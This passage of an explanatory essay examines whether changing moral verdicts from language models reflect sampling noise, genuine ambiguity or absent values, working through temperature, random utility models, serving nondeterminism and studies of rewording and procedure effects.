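# Noise, genuine ambiguity or absent values: how to interpret inconsistent moral verdicts from language models

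## Why a changing verdict can be read in three ways

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. People ask these models for moral advice, and researchers question them to find out which values they picked up in training. Their verdicts, meaning their answers about which option is right or who is at fault, often change. A model may give one verdict and then the opposite one when someone repeats the question, swaps the order of the options, or asks about a closely related case. Researchers disagree about what this means, and in particular whether a model whose verdicts change has any values at all.

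Suppose your mother is terminally ill and in constant pain, and she asks you to help her die. You can refuse or assist. If someone puts this dilemma to a model twenty times, in identical words and in a fresh conversation each time, the model might answer "refuse" 14 times and "assist" 6 times.

On the noise reading, the model has a settled leaning towards refusal, and the other six answers are slips produced by the randomness in how it picks words. On the ambiguity reading, the dilemma is so close that people waver on it too, and the 14 to 6 split accurately reflects how close it is. On the absence reading, the model has no stable way of weighing suffering against killing. The split is then a product of the phrasing, and listing the options in the other order might have made it 6 to 14.

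The split is consistent with all three readings. Twenty answers are a small sample, and a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time. Two thousand answers would give a more precise percentage, but even if we knew that the model refuses exactly 70% of the time, all three readings would remain possible. Telling them apart takes a different kind of evidence.

### Where the split comes from

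*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model writes an answer one token at a time. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or single characters. Given a prompt, it assigns every token a probability of coming next. A sampling routine draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Apart from small variations that the serving system can add, the prompt fixes the probabilities, and chance enters only at the draw.

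A model has a choice probability for each option even if somebody asks only once. Wasson and colleagues labelled two moral violations "1" and "2", asked which was worse, and read the probabilities of those two tokens before the model sampled an answer. Psychologists have to estimate the same quantity in people from repeated trials.

A setting called temperature controls how much of the model's distribution shows up in its answers. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is proportional to $\exp(z_i/T)$. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.7 at temperature 1, or odds of 7 to 3. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the odds to 49 to 9, so the model refuses about 84% of the time. At 0.2 it refuses almost 99% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, the refusal rate approaches 100%. Twenty identical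 answers at temperature zero are therefore weak evidence of a firm view, because the same model could still split 70:30 at temperature 1.

Reading a single token has two drawbacks. It measures the model's answer before the model has written out any reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues point to earlier findings that models reach different conclusions when they are allowed to elaborate first. It also requires access to the probabilities, which is why their study left out Anthropic's Claude. The alternative is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model reasons before it answers, the count reflects random sampling throughout its reasoning, so the choice probability describes the whole process rather than one word.

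Most of these experiments use a forced choice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical template, which presents two options and instructs the model to respond with only "A" or "B". This makes answers easy to count but leaves no way to report a tie. A model for which the options are exactly balanced and a model with no view on the matter both have to pick a letter.

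### Repeats, wordings and related cases

Researchers use "inconsistency" for several different things, and the three readings make different bets on each.

The simplest kind of change is between repeats of the same prompt, and the rate of such changes is the noise floor. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) ran 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum through four models, three times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%.

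When verdicts change between wordings of one case, the rate of change has to be compared with the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change when the same wording is run again. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found an average noise floor of 8.3%. Trivial edits, such as altering the weather or deleting one sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, so they had no visible effect beyond noise. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%, which random word selection can't account for.

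Verdicts can also change between related cases, where the questions differ but the answers ought to fit together. It can be hard to tell whether they ought to. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compares answers to questions such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal. A yes to one usually goes with a yes to the other, but as the paper notes, someone can object to a practice morally and still not want it banned.

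That difficulty affects some of the most alarming numbers. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three small open models to reason within one ethical school, translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions. The contradiction rate reached 78% for some combinations of school and scenario. They conclude that such a model fails to represent its own commitments. However, they collected only one reply to each of three questions per scenario, and the questions differed slightly in the moral tension they raised. Some of the contradictions may be reasonable responses to different questions, and some may be variation that would also have appeared if the same question had been repeated.

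A model's verdicts on related cases can form a cycle, which looks wrong whatever one's moral theory. Wasson and colleagues illustrate this with a military example. An attack on target A will force civilians to watch soldiers die, an attack on B will damage an ally's tanks, and an attack on C will destroy a religious site. A model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each verdict can come with a respectable justification, but no set of wrongness scores for the three attacks can agree with all three verdicts, because A would have to score higher than itself.

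This is a cycle, and it violates transitivity, which requires that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z. Completeness requires that any two options can be compared, even if they turn out to be equally bad. If a set of judgments is transitive and complete, it can be represented by a single ranking, with ties allowed, and each option can be given a number so that worse options have higher numbers. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent.

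Real choices come as probabilities, so the definitions need some slack. Random utility models supply it by letting the value of each option vary from one choice to the next. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, the value of x follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, independently of the others, and the option with the higher value on the occasion wins:

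$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Put the 70% from the opening example into this formula and the gap between refusing and assisting comes out at about half of the combined standard deviation. That is all it gives. A wide gap with a lot of random variation produces 70%, and so does a narrow gap with little. The first is what people mean by noise and the second is what they mean by a close call, and a single choice probability can't separate them.

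In this model the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so majority choices never form a cycle. But a cycle doesn't prove that there are no values. Wasson and colleagues also consider a chooser who holds several complete rankings and draws one of them on each occasion. If the rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, each used a third of the time, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three, even though every judgment comes from a transitive ranking.

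### What each reading predicts

If the noise reading is right, the majority verdict should settle when a case is repeated often enough, and lowering the temperature should make the slips disappear. Rewording a case without changing its substance should flip no more verdicts than repeating it does, and the majority verdicts over many cases should fit a single ranking. The results of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's trivial edits fit this reading well. The results of the changes of viewpoint don't, unless who tells the story is morally relevant, which is arguable.

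If the ambiguity reading is right, verdicts should change only in close cases. Verdicts on clear cases should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded, and a model that is free to express doubt should express it about the cases where its verdict changes. Moore and colleagues found part of this pattern. On a scale of inconsistency with a maximum of about 0.46, the chat version of Llama 3 scored around 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and the 84 human participants on this measure were uneven in a similar way. The base model, trained only to predict text, scored roughly 0.2 and 0.1, so the humanlike unevenness was much weaker before post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant).

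If verdicts change mostly in close cases, that is poor evidence for ambiguity over noise, because noise would produce the same pattern. Small random variation can reverse a verdict only when the two options are nearly tied. Signs of doubt would favour ambiguity specifically, but a forced choice doesn't record them.

On the absence reading, the model has no values, so irrelevant features should change its verdicts on clear cases as well as close ones, and a preference ranking fitted to its answers on one set of questions should fail to predict its answers on the next. To explain the second prediction, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that someone who really prefers A to B should, except in unusual circumstances, also prefer an improved A to B, and that if they don't, their first choice was hardly a preference. They distinguish between people who see language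 models as text generators with no underlying values and those who follow Mazeika and colleagues, whose experiments showed preferences becoming more coherent as models grew larger.

Failing a consistency test can count against a model having values, but if a model passes, harder tests are still needed to rule out that it has none. Moore and colleagues treat consistency as a necessary condition for having a value. Wasson and colleagues say the same of a ranking, and add that a process devoid of moral content could produce one. For example, a model that always picks the first option has no view on anything, yet it gives the same answer in twenty repeats out of twenty, at any temperature. Only swapping the options shows that it is choosing by position.

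The same reading need not apply to every case or every model. A model might always judge cruelty to be worse than rudeness, waver over assisted suicide because the considerations balance, and have no stable disposition on questions its training never covered.

### Early evidence: Delphi and MoralChoice

The problem is older than current chatbots. In October 2021 the research institute Allen AI released Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million human judgments about everyday situations, which labelled any action typed into it as good, bad or discretionary. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave it standard morality questionnaires and sorted the inconsistencies in its answers. Some inconsistencies came from wording, as when Delphi's answers disagreed both with the claim that conforming to tradition can never be wrong and with the claim that it may be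 wrong. Others were between related statements. Religious tradition as a justification scored 3.5 out of 10, while agreement with the scriptures scored 10. There were also inconsistencies between principles and cases. Delphi's answers rejected every questionnaire item that approved of harming some people for a greater good, but rated it acceptable to divert a runaway trolley onto one man to save five.

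Fraser and colleagues expected Delphi to be somewhat inconsistent, because its training data averaged over many annotators who disagreed with each other. They nevertheless concluded that it had a "surprisingly consistent ethical framework", with exceptions. They also doubted that human inconsistency excuses inconsistency in a model. People are inconsistent partly because of emotion and self-interest, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be in a program.

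A year later, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced MoralChoice, a survey that compares clear and ambiguous cases directly. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is plainly better (a driver waits for a pedestrian or runs them over) and 680 in which neither is, including the opening example of the dying mother. The researchers put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the options. At temperature 1, they collected five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones.

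Scherrer and colleagues used six question forms to measure uncertainty within a wording separately from disagreement across wordings. A pooled percentage mixes the two. If a model always refuses under one wording and always assists under another, it has no uncertainty within either wording, but its pooled answers split 50:50. A model that splits evenly under every wording gives the same pooled result.

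As the ambiguity reading predicts, most models chose the commonsense action in clear scenarios and divided their answers in ambiguous ones. But three small OpenAI models divided their answers even in clear scenarios, because they answered each wording of the question consistently but gave different answers to different wordings. The smallest models from Google and BigScience divided their answers in clear scenarios whatever the wording. Several of the larger models, including GPT-4, favored one action by about 80 to 20 on average even in scenarios chosen for having no clear answer. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also agreed closely with one another, and all four strongly favored refusing the mother's request. Scherrer and colleagues hypothesize that training on human preference data produced these leanings.

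The handling of refusals weakens the evidence about model uncertainty. Some commercial models declined to answer a small set of the questions, so the prompts included an instruction not to refuse. When a model gave no valid answer to some form of a question, the analysis used a choice probability of 0.5, which makes a refusal look the same as an even split.

The 28 models are long out of date, but the scenarios are still in use. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) draws on all 1,367 to measure how often two models choose the same action. Two models answering at random would agree about 49% of the time.

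## Sampling noise: how much verdicts vary when nothing changes

On the noise interpretation, the underlying values of the options stay fixed, and verdicts change because a random shock is added to those values at each choice. This interpretation is precise enough for us to predict how often a model's verdict on the dying mother will change.

### Fixed values and random shocks

The random utility formula that Mazeika and colleagues use goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Suppose that refusing has a mean value 0.5 higher than assisting, and that each value varies with a standard deviation of 1. Independent variances add, so the difference between the two values has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Refusing wins whenever that difference is positive:

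$$P(\text{refuse over assist}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.354) \approx 0.64$$

With the same gap and standard deviations of 0.25, the choice probability rises to about 0.92.

The Bradley-Terry model is a close relative with simpler arithmetic. It gives each option a score $\theta$, and the difference between two scores is the log odds of choosing one over the other:

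$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{e^{\theta_x}}{e^{\theta_x} + e^{\theta_y}}$$

Researchers use the Bradley-Terry model to turn many pairwise comparisons into one scale, as *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) does for texts. In this model, a choice probability of 0.64 corresponds to a score gap of about 0.58.

This formula also describes how a language model picks between two single-token answers, if $\theta$ stands for the token's raw score divided by the temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explains that drawing a token from the model's distribution gives the same probabilities as adding a random shock to every raw score and picking the token with the highest total. The shocks follow a skewed bell curve (the type I extreme value distribution), and the temperature sets their size.

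"The model samples from a distribution" and "the model has fixed values and makes random slips" can describe the same process. Choice probabilities for a single pair of options can't rule out the second description, the noise reading, because some gap in value would produce any probability observed.

A third option makes the reading testable. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C about 84% of the time under Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the two 7:3 odds to get 49:9. Thurstone's version with equal variances gives about 85%. A model that splits evenly between A and C doesn't have one fixed score per option. Tests of whether a single ranking underlies a model's choices check for failures of this kind.

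There is also a way to separate a narrow gap from a lot of noise, which is to measure the gap by other means. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten frontier models rate both courses of action in 20 moral dilemmas on numerical scales. The difference between the two average ratings gives the model's stance $\theta$, from −1 to 1. Huang then fitted a curve to the models' yes-or-no answers. Leaving aside the effects of phrasing, which the full version includes, the probability of choosing the favoured course is

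$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta/s}}$$

With a slight leaning of 0.1, the model chooses the favoured course 88% of the time when $s$ is 0.05 and 55% of the time when $s$ is 0.5.

Huang calls $s$ moral decisiveness. A model with a small $s$ switches sharply from one verdict to the other as its stance crosses zero, and a model with a large $s$ hedges. On the noise reading, $s$ is the size of the random shocks. The curve fits equally well under either interpretation, so even an independent measure of the gap doesn't settle whether the spread is error or hesitation.

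Both Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry make slips rare when the gap is wide. A language model might also lapse occasionally regardless of the options, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) allows for this by assuming that the model picks between the two options at random with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the model gives the wrong answer 5% of the time even in the clearest case. Occasional reversals on clear cases are therefore compatible with settled values, as long as they occur at a similar low rate across those cases.

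### What repeated questions can show

If a model refuses with probability $p$, two independent answers disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and three all agree with probability $p^3 + (1-p)^3$. When $p = 0.7$, two answers disagree 42% of the time and three all agree 37% of the time.

| Choice probability | Two runs disagree | Three runs agree | Majority of 3 picks the favoured option | Majority of 21 does |
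| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | no favoured option | no favoured option |
| 0.7 | 42% | 37% | 78% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 73% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 2% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Someone who asks a model the same question twice and gets opposite verdicts has therefore learned little. The same goes for contradictory answers to related questions. Suppose two questions call for the same answer, and the model gives that answer to each with probability 0.9. If we ask each question once, the two answers will conflict 18% of the time, even though the model's majority verdicts agree.

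Cycles also turn up by chance. A model that prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, and A to C with probability 0.84, fits a single ranking perfectly, but if a researcher asks each of the three questions once, the answers form a cycle about 15% of the time. A model that picked each answer at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Researchers who count cycles in single answers need to subtract the rate expected by chance before they conclude anything about values.

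If noise explains the inconsistent verdicts, averaging over repeated answers solves the problem. Over enough repeats, the model picks the option with the higher mean value more than half the time, and its majority verdicts across many pairs rank the options by mean value. The size of each majority also shows how large the gap in mean value is relative to the noise.

When two options are nearly tied, detecting a preference takes many samples: roughly 10,000 answers to distinguish a choice probability of 0.51 from an even split. Averaging can't remove a bias that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as a tendency to pick the first option.

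Where the provider reveals token probabilities, reading them takes fewer queries than counting repeated answers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) compared the two methods on simulated purchases of Pampers over 1,000 runs. At temperature 1, both gave nearly the same average market share, but the estimates from counting varied much more from run to run. Below temperature 1, counting overstated the share of the leading option. A researcher who averages answers at a low temperature can still learn which option a model favours but will overestimate how strongly the model favours it.

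### What temperature zero removes and what it leaves

At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely token instead of drawing one at random, so if the verdict is the first token, the model always gives the verdict it would give most often when sampled.

This shortcut can fail when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose a model's reasoning about the dying mother starts with her pain 40% of the time, with the law 30% of the time, and with the duty to protect life 30% of the time. The first opening always leads it to assist, and the other two always lead it to refuse. At temperature 1 the model refuses in 60% of conversations. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely opening, her pain, and so it always gives the minority verdict, which is to assist. It would also be odd to call the refusals slips, because the model reached them by considering different reasons.

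Temperature zero doesn't make answers fully repeatable in practice either. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draws.

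In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical.

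The texts differed, but both birthplaces are correct. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-4o mini's text differed about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, so its conclusions changed at most that often.

When a verdict is a single token, the serving system can flip it only if the leading options are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in batches of 32. The model's preferred next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05, which amounts to a split of about 51 to 49 between two options. In the less precise number format they treat as standard for deployment, the typical gap at a flip was 0.125, or about 53 to 47.

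A long chain of reasoning has many such ties. In the same study, before any special training, batching changed at least one token in 54% of the generated solutions to maths word problems. Once a token changes, the reasoning after it can go a different way, so a model that reasons at length may change its verdict at temperature zero even if the choice between verdicts at the final step is never close.

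Above temperature zero, server variation changes the choice probability itself. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran prompts 50 times each and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied across runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed, and the effect was similar in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Only about 1% of the probabilities varied by 5 percentage points or more. This variation is minor compared with the effect of random sampling, which alone makes two runs disagree 42% of the time when the choice probability is 0.7.

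### How much moral verdicts vary

Recent models usually repeat their verdicts when asked only whether an action is permissible. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Each model answered every scenario three times in instant mode and three times in thinking mode, which lets it reason first. Gemini's instant mode used minimal reasoning, the lowest setting available. Depending on the model and mode, the verdict varied across the three answers on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios. That is lower than the 4 to 13% that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for Reddit conflicts, where the models chose among five verdicts rather than two.

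Three answers per scenario are too few to show whether the variation is concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across all of them. Seven varying scenarios are about what one would expect if nine scenarios were pure coin flips and the other 91 were certain, or if the model gave its favoured verdict 97.6% of the time on every scenario. The first pattern would suggest a few real dilemmas, and the second would suggest a low rate of random lapses. Madur also ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature zero, where even a scenario that splits 60:40 at temperature 1 may give three identical answers.

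Switching from instant to thinking mode changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Some of these changes may also be noise. If a model is equally likely to give either verdict on a scenario, two majority votes of three answers each will disagree about half the time, so nine such scenarios would produce four or five changes on average even if thinking had no effect.

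The models were less consistent in their reasons than in their verdicts. Madur asked them to name the ethical framework behind each verdict, such as utilitarian or deontological, and the label varied across repeats on 4 to 22 scenarios. Some extra variation is unsurprising, since there were six labels to choose from and only two verdicts. The labels are also self-reports, and Madur found that they didn't always match the wording of the model's reasoning. Still, a model can repeat a verdict while changing its account of why the verdict is right. That account matters if values are dispositions to give some considerations more weight than others.

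Verdicts vary more on finer rating scales. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) presented each healthcare vignette to 19 model configurations ten times and recorded how often a model gave its most common rating. The median was between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The study compares this with a chance level of 20% on a five-point scale, but that is too low, because the most common rating in ten random ones would make up about 38% of them on average. The medians were still well above that.

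Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's ratings vary when the same question is repeated. They had 15 models play 100 characters and answer a 30-item moral questionnaire, rating each item from 0 to 5 ten times at temperature 0.1. They took the standard deviation of the ratings for each character and item, and defined robustness as 1 divided by the average of these standard deviations, so a higher score means steadier answers.

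Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108, an average standard deviation of 0.009 points. DeepSeek V3 and Grok 4 scored about 3.3, or 0.3 points. A model could have a standard deviation of 0.3 by giving an item one rating nine times in ten and the neighbouring rating once. Its ratings would vary more at temperature 1, because odds of 9 to 1 at temperature 0.1 correspond to odds of only about 5 to 4 at temperature 1.

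Costa and colleagues also used token probabilities to calculate how robustness depends on temperature for five OpenAI models. Robustness falls steeply as temperature rises, and it grows without limit as temperature approaches zero because the standard deviation also approaches zero. A robustness score is therefore meaningless unless you know the temperature used. The ranking of the five models was more informative, since their robustness curves didn't cross in the temperature range studied. Repeated sampling of the smallest models at three temperatures agreed well with the calculated curves.

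The developer mattered far more than model size. Model family accounted for about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and larger models weren't systematically steadier than smaller ones from the same developer. Costa and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training determines robustness. That is plausible, but they compared finished models without varying the training, and developers differ in other ways too. Even the temperature setting may not be comparable across developers, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) warns in its comparison of GPT-4o and Claude.

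### From random variation to sound values

Random variation between repeats doesn't show that a model's values are sound. The sampling routine produces random answers from any distribution it receives, so randomness shows only that the model's answer is a distribution, which is consistent with all three readings. Random variation is still a reason to avoid hasty criticism, since even a coherent chooser will contradict itself fairly often when asked each question only once.

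Lowering the temperature until the minority answers disappear doesn't fix the argument, because even a 51:49 split at temperature 1 becomes about 98:2 at temperature 0.01.

Costa and colleagues used the same temperature setting for every model and found a thirtyfold range in robustness. Unless the providers implement temperature very differently, most of that range must come from the scores the models assign to the possible answers rather than from the sampling routine. The gaps between those scores are a property of the model, and they could reflect doubt or a lack of any view just as well as error.

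If the variation reflects doubt, the minority answers aren't mistakes. A model might assign 70% confidence to refusal and give verdicts in that proportion. Taking the majority verdict would then return "refuse" and discard the evidence of the model's uncertainty.

Low variation doesn't guarantee sound values either. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned small models with a penalty that applied whenever the top two tokens were too close, regardless of which one was correct. On maths problems, this reduced token flips by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Post-training could in principle make moral verdicts more consistent in the same way, without making them better.

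Madur's results include consistent verdicts that are hard to interpret. In instant mode, the five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios, including torture in a ticking-bomb case and pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others. On average, only about half of the possible pairs of models agreed on these 21. No model varied on more than 7 scenarios when asked again, so each kept giving the same verdict on most of the 21. The models may hold different, settled views on these questions, or they may have ended up on different sides of a close call, with training or a low temperature hiding how close it was. Repeating the same prompt at the same settings would not show which explanation is right.

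## Changes of wording, order and answer format

Repeating a prompt shows how much a model's verdicts vary, but not why. A researcher can learn more by changing something in the prompt that shouldn't matter morally and checking whether the verdicts change. Sampling noise changes individual answers but not the choice probability, whereas a systematic effect shifts that probability and so recurs whenever the researcher makes the same change.

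### Separating a systematic effect from noise

Suppose a model refuses to help the dying mother with choice probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. If we ask once under each wording, the two verdicts differ with probability

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

If the wording has no effect, $q$ equals $p$ and the flip rate is the noise floor, which is 42% at $p = 0.7$. If the new wording lowers the refusal rate from 0.7 to 0.3, the flip rate rises only to 58%.

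The direction of the flips shows the effect of wording more clearly. When the wording has no effect, 21% of the pairs flip from "refuse" to "assist" and 21% flip the other way. When the new wording lowers the refusal rate from 0.7 to 0.3, the figures are 49% and 9%. The 40-point difference equals the drop in the refusal rate, since $p(1-q) - (1-p)q = p - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the refusal rates under the original and new wording.

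Both the flip rate and the direction of change are needed to detect the effects of an edit. If a model splits evenly between refusing and assisting under the first wording, the flip rate is 50% whatever the second wording does, even if it makes the model refuse every time. Only the direction shows that effect. An edit might also push the model towards refusal on some dilemmas and towards assistance on others. These shifts cancel out across the set of dilemmas, so they show up only as a flip rate above the noise floor.

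### Retelling the same conflict

The largest experiment of this kind, by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, used 2,939 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. Three were surface edits, two changed the point of view, and six added a sentence meant to sway the judge. Four other models then judged the rewritten posts at temperature 0.4, giving about 129,000 verdicts. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or ask for more information. A flip is a verdict that differs from the model's majority verdict over three runs of the original post.

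| Model | Three runs of the original disagree | Surface edits flip | Point-of-view edits flip | Persuasion cues flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the flips from surface edits as noise, which slightly understates the effect of the edits. GPT-4.1's verdicts flipped at almost twice the rate of its noise floor. That floor is also too high for this comparison, because it counts a post as inconsistent if any of three runs differs, while a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict once in a hundred answers, three runs fail to agree about 3% of the time, but a single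 new run differs from the majority only about 1% of the time. With two possible verdicts, a comparable floor would be between a third and two-thirds of the figure in the table, or roughly 3 to 5.5% overall.

The surface edits probably have an effect, perhaps of two to five percentage points. Some of it may come from unintended changes made during rewriting. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict, but one flagged unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8. An effect this small is still close to what we would expect under the noise reading.

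Noise can't explain the flips from point-of-view edits, but point of view may not explain them either. The original posts are already in the first person. The "first-person" rewrite kept the same narrator, removed the Reddit slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?", and 21.3% of verdicts flipped. The third-person rewrite, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3%. Changing the narrator therefore added only about six percentage points to the flip rate from changing the vocabulary.

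The question put to the models also changed. For the original posts, the prompt asks whether the poster is "the asshole" and offers the forum's own labels. For the rewrites, it asks who is in the wrong or at fault and offers new labels, which don't always mean the same thing as the forum's. In the prompts that ask for an explanation first, the forum label "NTA" means that the other party is to blame, while its first-person counterpart means only that the poster is not in the wrong. A model could therefore judge the conflict the same way each time and still give verdicts that fall into different categories.

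Who tells the story can also be morally relevant. People who describe their own quarrels choose which facts to include, so a judge has more reason to discount their account than a neutral one in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act appears. The verdicts that flipped in their study moved from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one, as we would expect from a judge who no longer relies on one side's account.

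The same movement would occur if models tend to side with the person asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues in which models affirmed both sides in nearly half of such conflicts when each side presented its own case. That favours this explanation but doesn't settle what happened in this experiment.

The persuasion cues show why the direction of flips matters. They flipped 10.8% of verdicts, not far above the rate for surface edits, but most of the flips went in one direction. When the added sentence suggested that the narrator was at fault, 1,931 verdicts changed from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 601 changed the other way. The most effective cue was a report that other people thought the narrator was wrong, which raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points.

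Adding self-justification to the posts raised the overall share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious, and three of the four models said no one was at fault. After Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

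The models may have been right to take these sentences into account. Friends' opinions are testimony, and "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a fact about the narrator's conduct. A confident denial may suggest that he hasn't considered her side. These flips are systematic, but a person with settled values might change their verdict for the same reasons.

### Changing the task and leaving the story alone

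That defence is harder to make when the story stays the same and only the procedure changes. In the standard procedure, the model gives its verdict and then explains it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested three alternatives on 1,200 texts, including originals and rewrites. In one, they asked for the explanation first. In another, they moved the instructions into the system message, a separate field where developers normally put standing instructions. In the third, they gave the model only the story, with no instructions.

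On the unaltered posts in this sample, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and using the system message changed 22.5%. Across the whole sample, the structured procedures produced matching verdicts only 67.6% of the time. The study concludes that procedure affects verdicts more than any change to the story does.

That conclusion rests on an uneven comparison, because the noise floor for the full set is too low a benchmark for this sample. The sample of 1,200 posts contains equal numbers from four verdict categories, based on GPT-4.1's first verdicts. In the full set, the models blamed the other party in 55.6% of cases, and those verdicts rarely flipped (8.9% under the edits to the story). "No one at fault" flipped 54.0% of the time and "everyone at fault" 50.6%. Half of the sample comes from these last two categories, so we should expect more flips from any change,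 and even from a plain repeat.

Even so, some of the effects are too large to dismiss. GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts when a prompt was repeated, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system message, compared with 11% for Claude. That version also had shorter definitions of the labels, so the move may not be the only cause. Either way, a model can give almost identical verdicts on repeated runs and still depend heavily on how the task is set up, so its verdicts in a test may not carry over to a product.

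Asking for the explanation first is a substantive change because it lets a model weigh both sides in writing before it chooses. When asked this way, the four models blamed a single party slightly less often (67.2% of verdicts, compared with 71.0%). Answers can reasonably differ when one procedure allows more thought than the other.

With no instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. But here the models wrote free-form advice, which GPT-4.1-mini sorted into the five categories, and much of the 55% could be sorting error. In a check of 59 responses, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with one human rater on 47.5% and with the other on 55.9%, while the two raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. The sorting was far more reliable on whether the advice blamed the narrator, and verdicts against the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without instructions, the models mostly offered support and practical suggestions.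 This shift might reflect a change in moral judgment, or only that the models treat a request for help as a different task from a request for a verdict.

### Why unstable cases flip more often

To find out whether some posts are more fragile than others, van Nuenen and Sachdeva put 200 of the originals to each model 15 times and calculated the normalized entropy of the verdicts:

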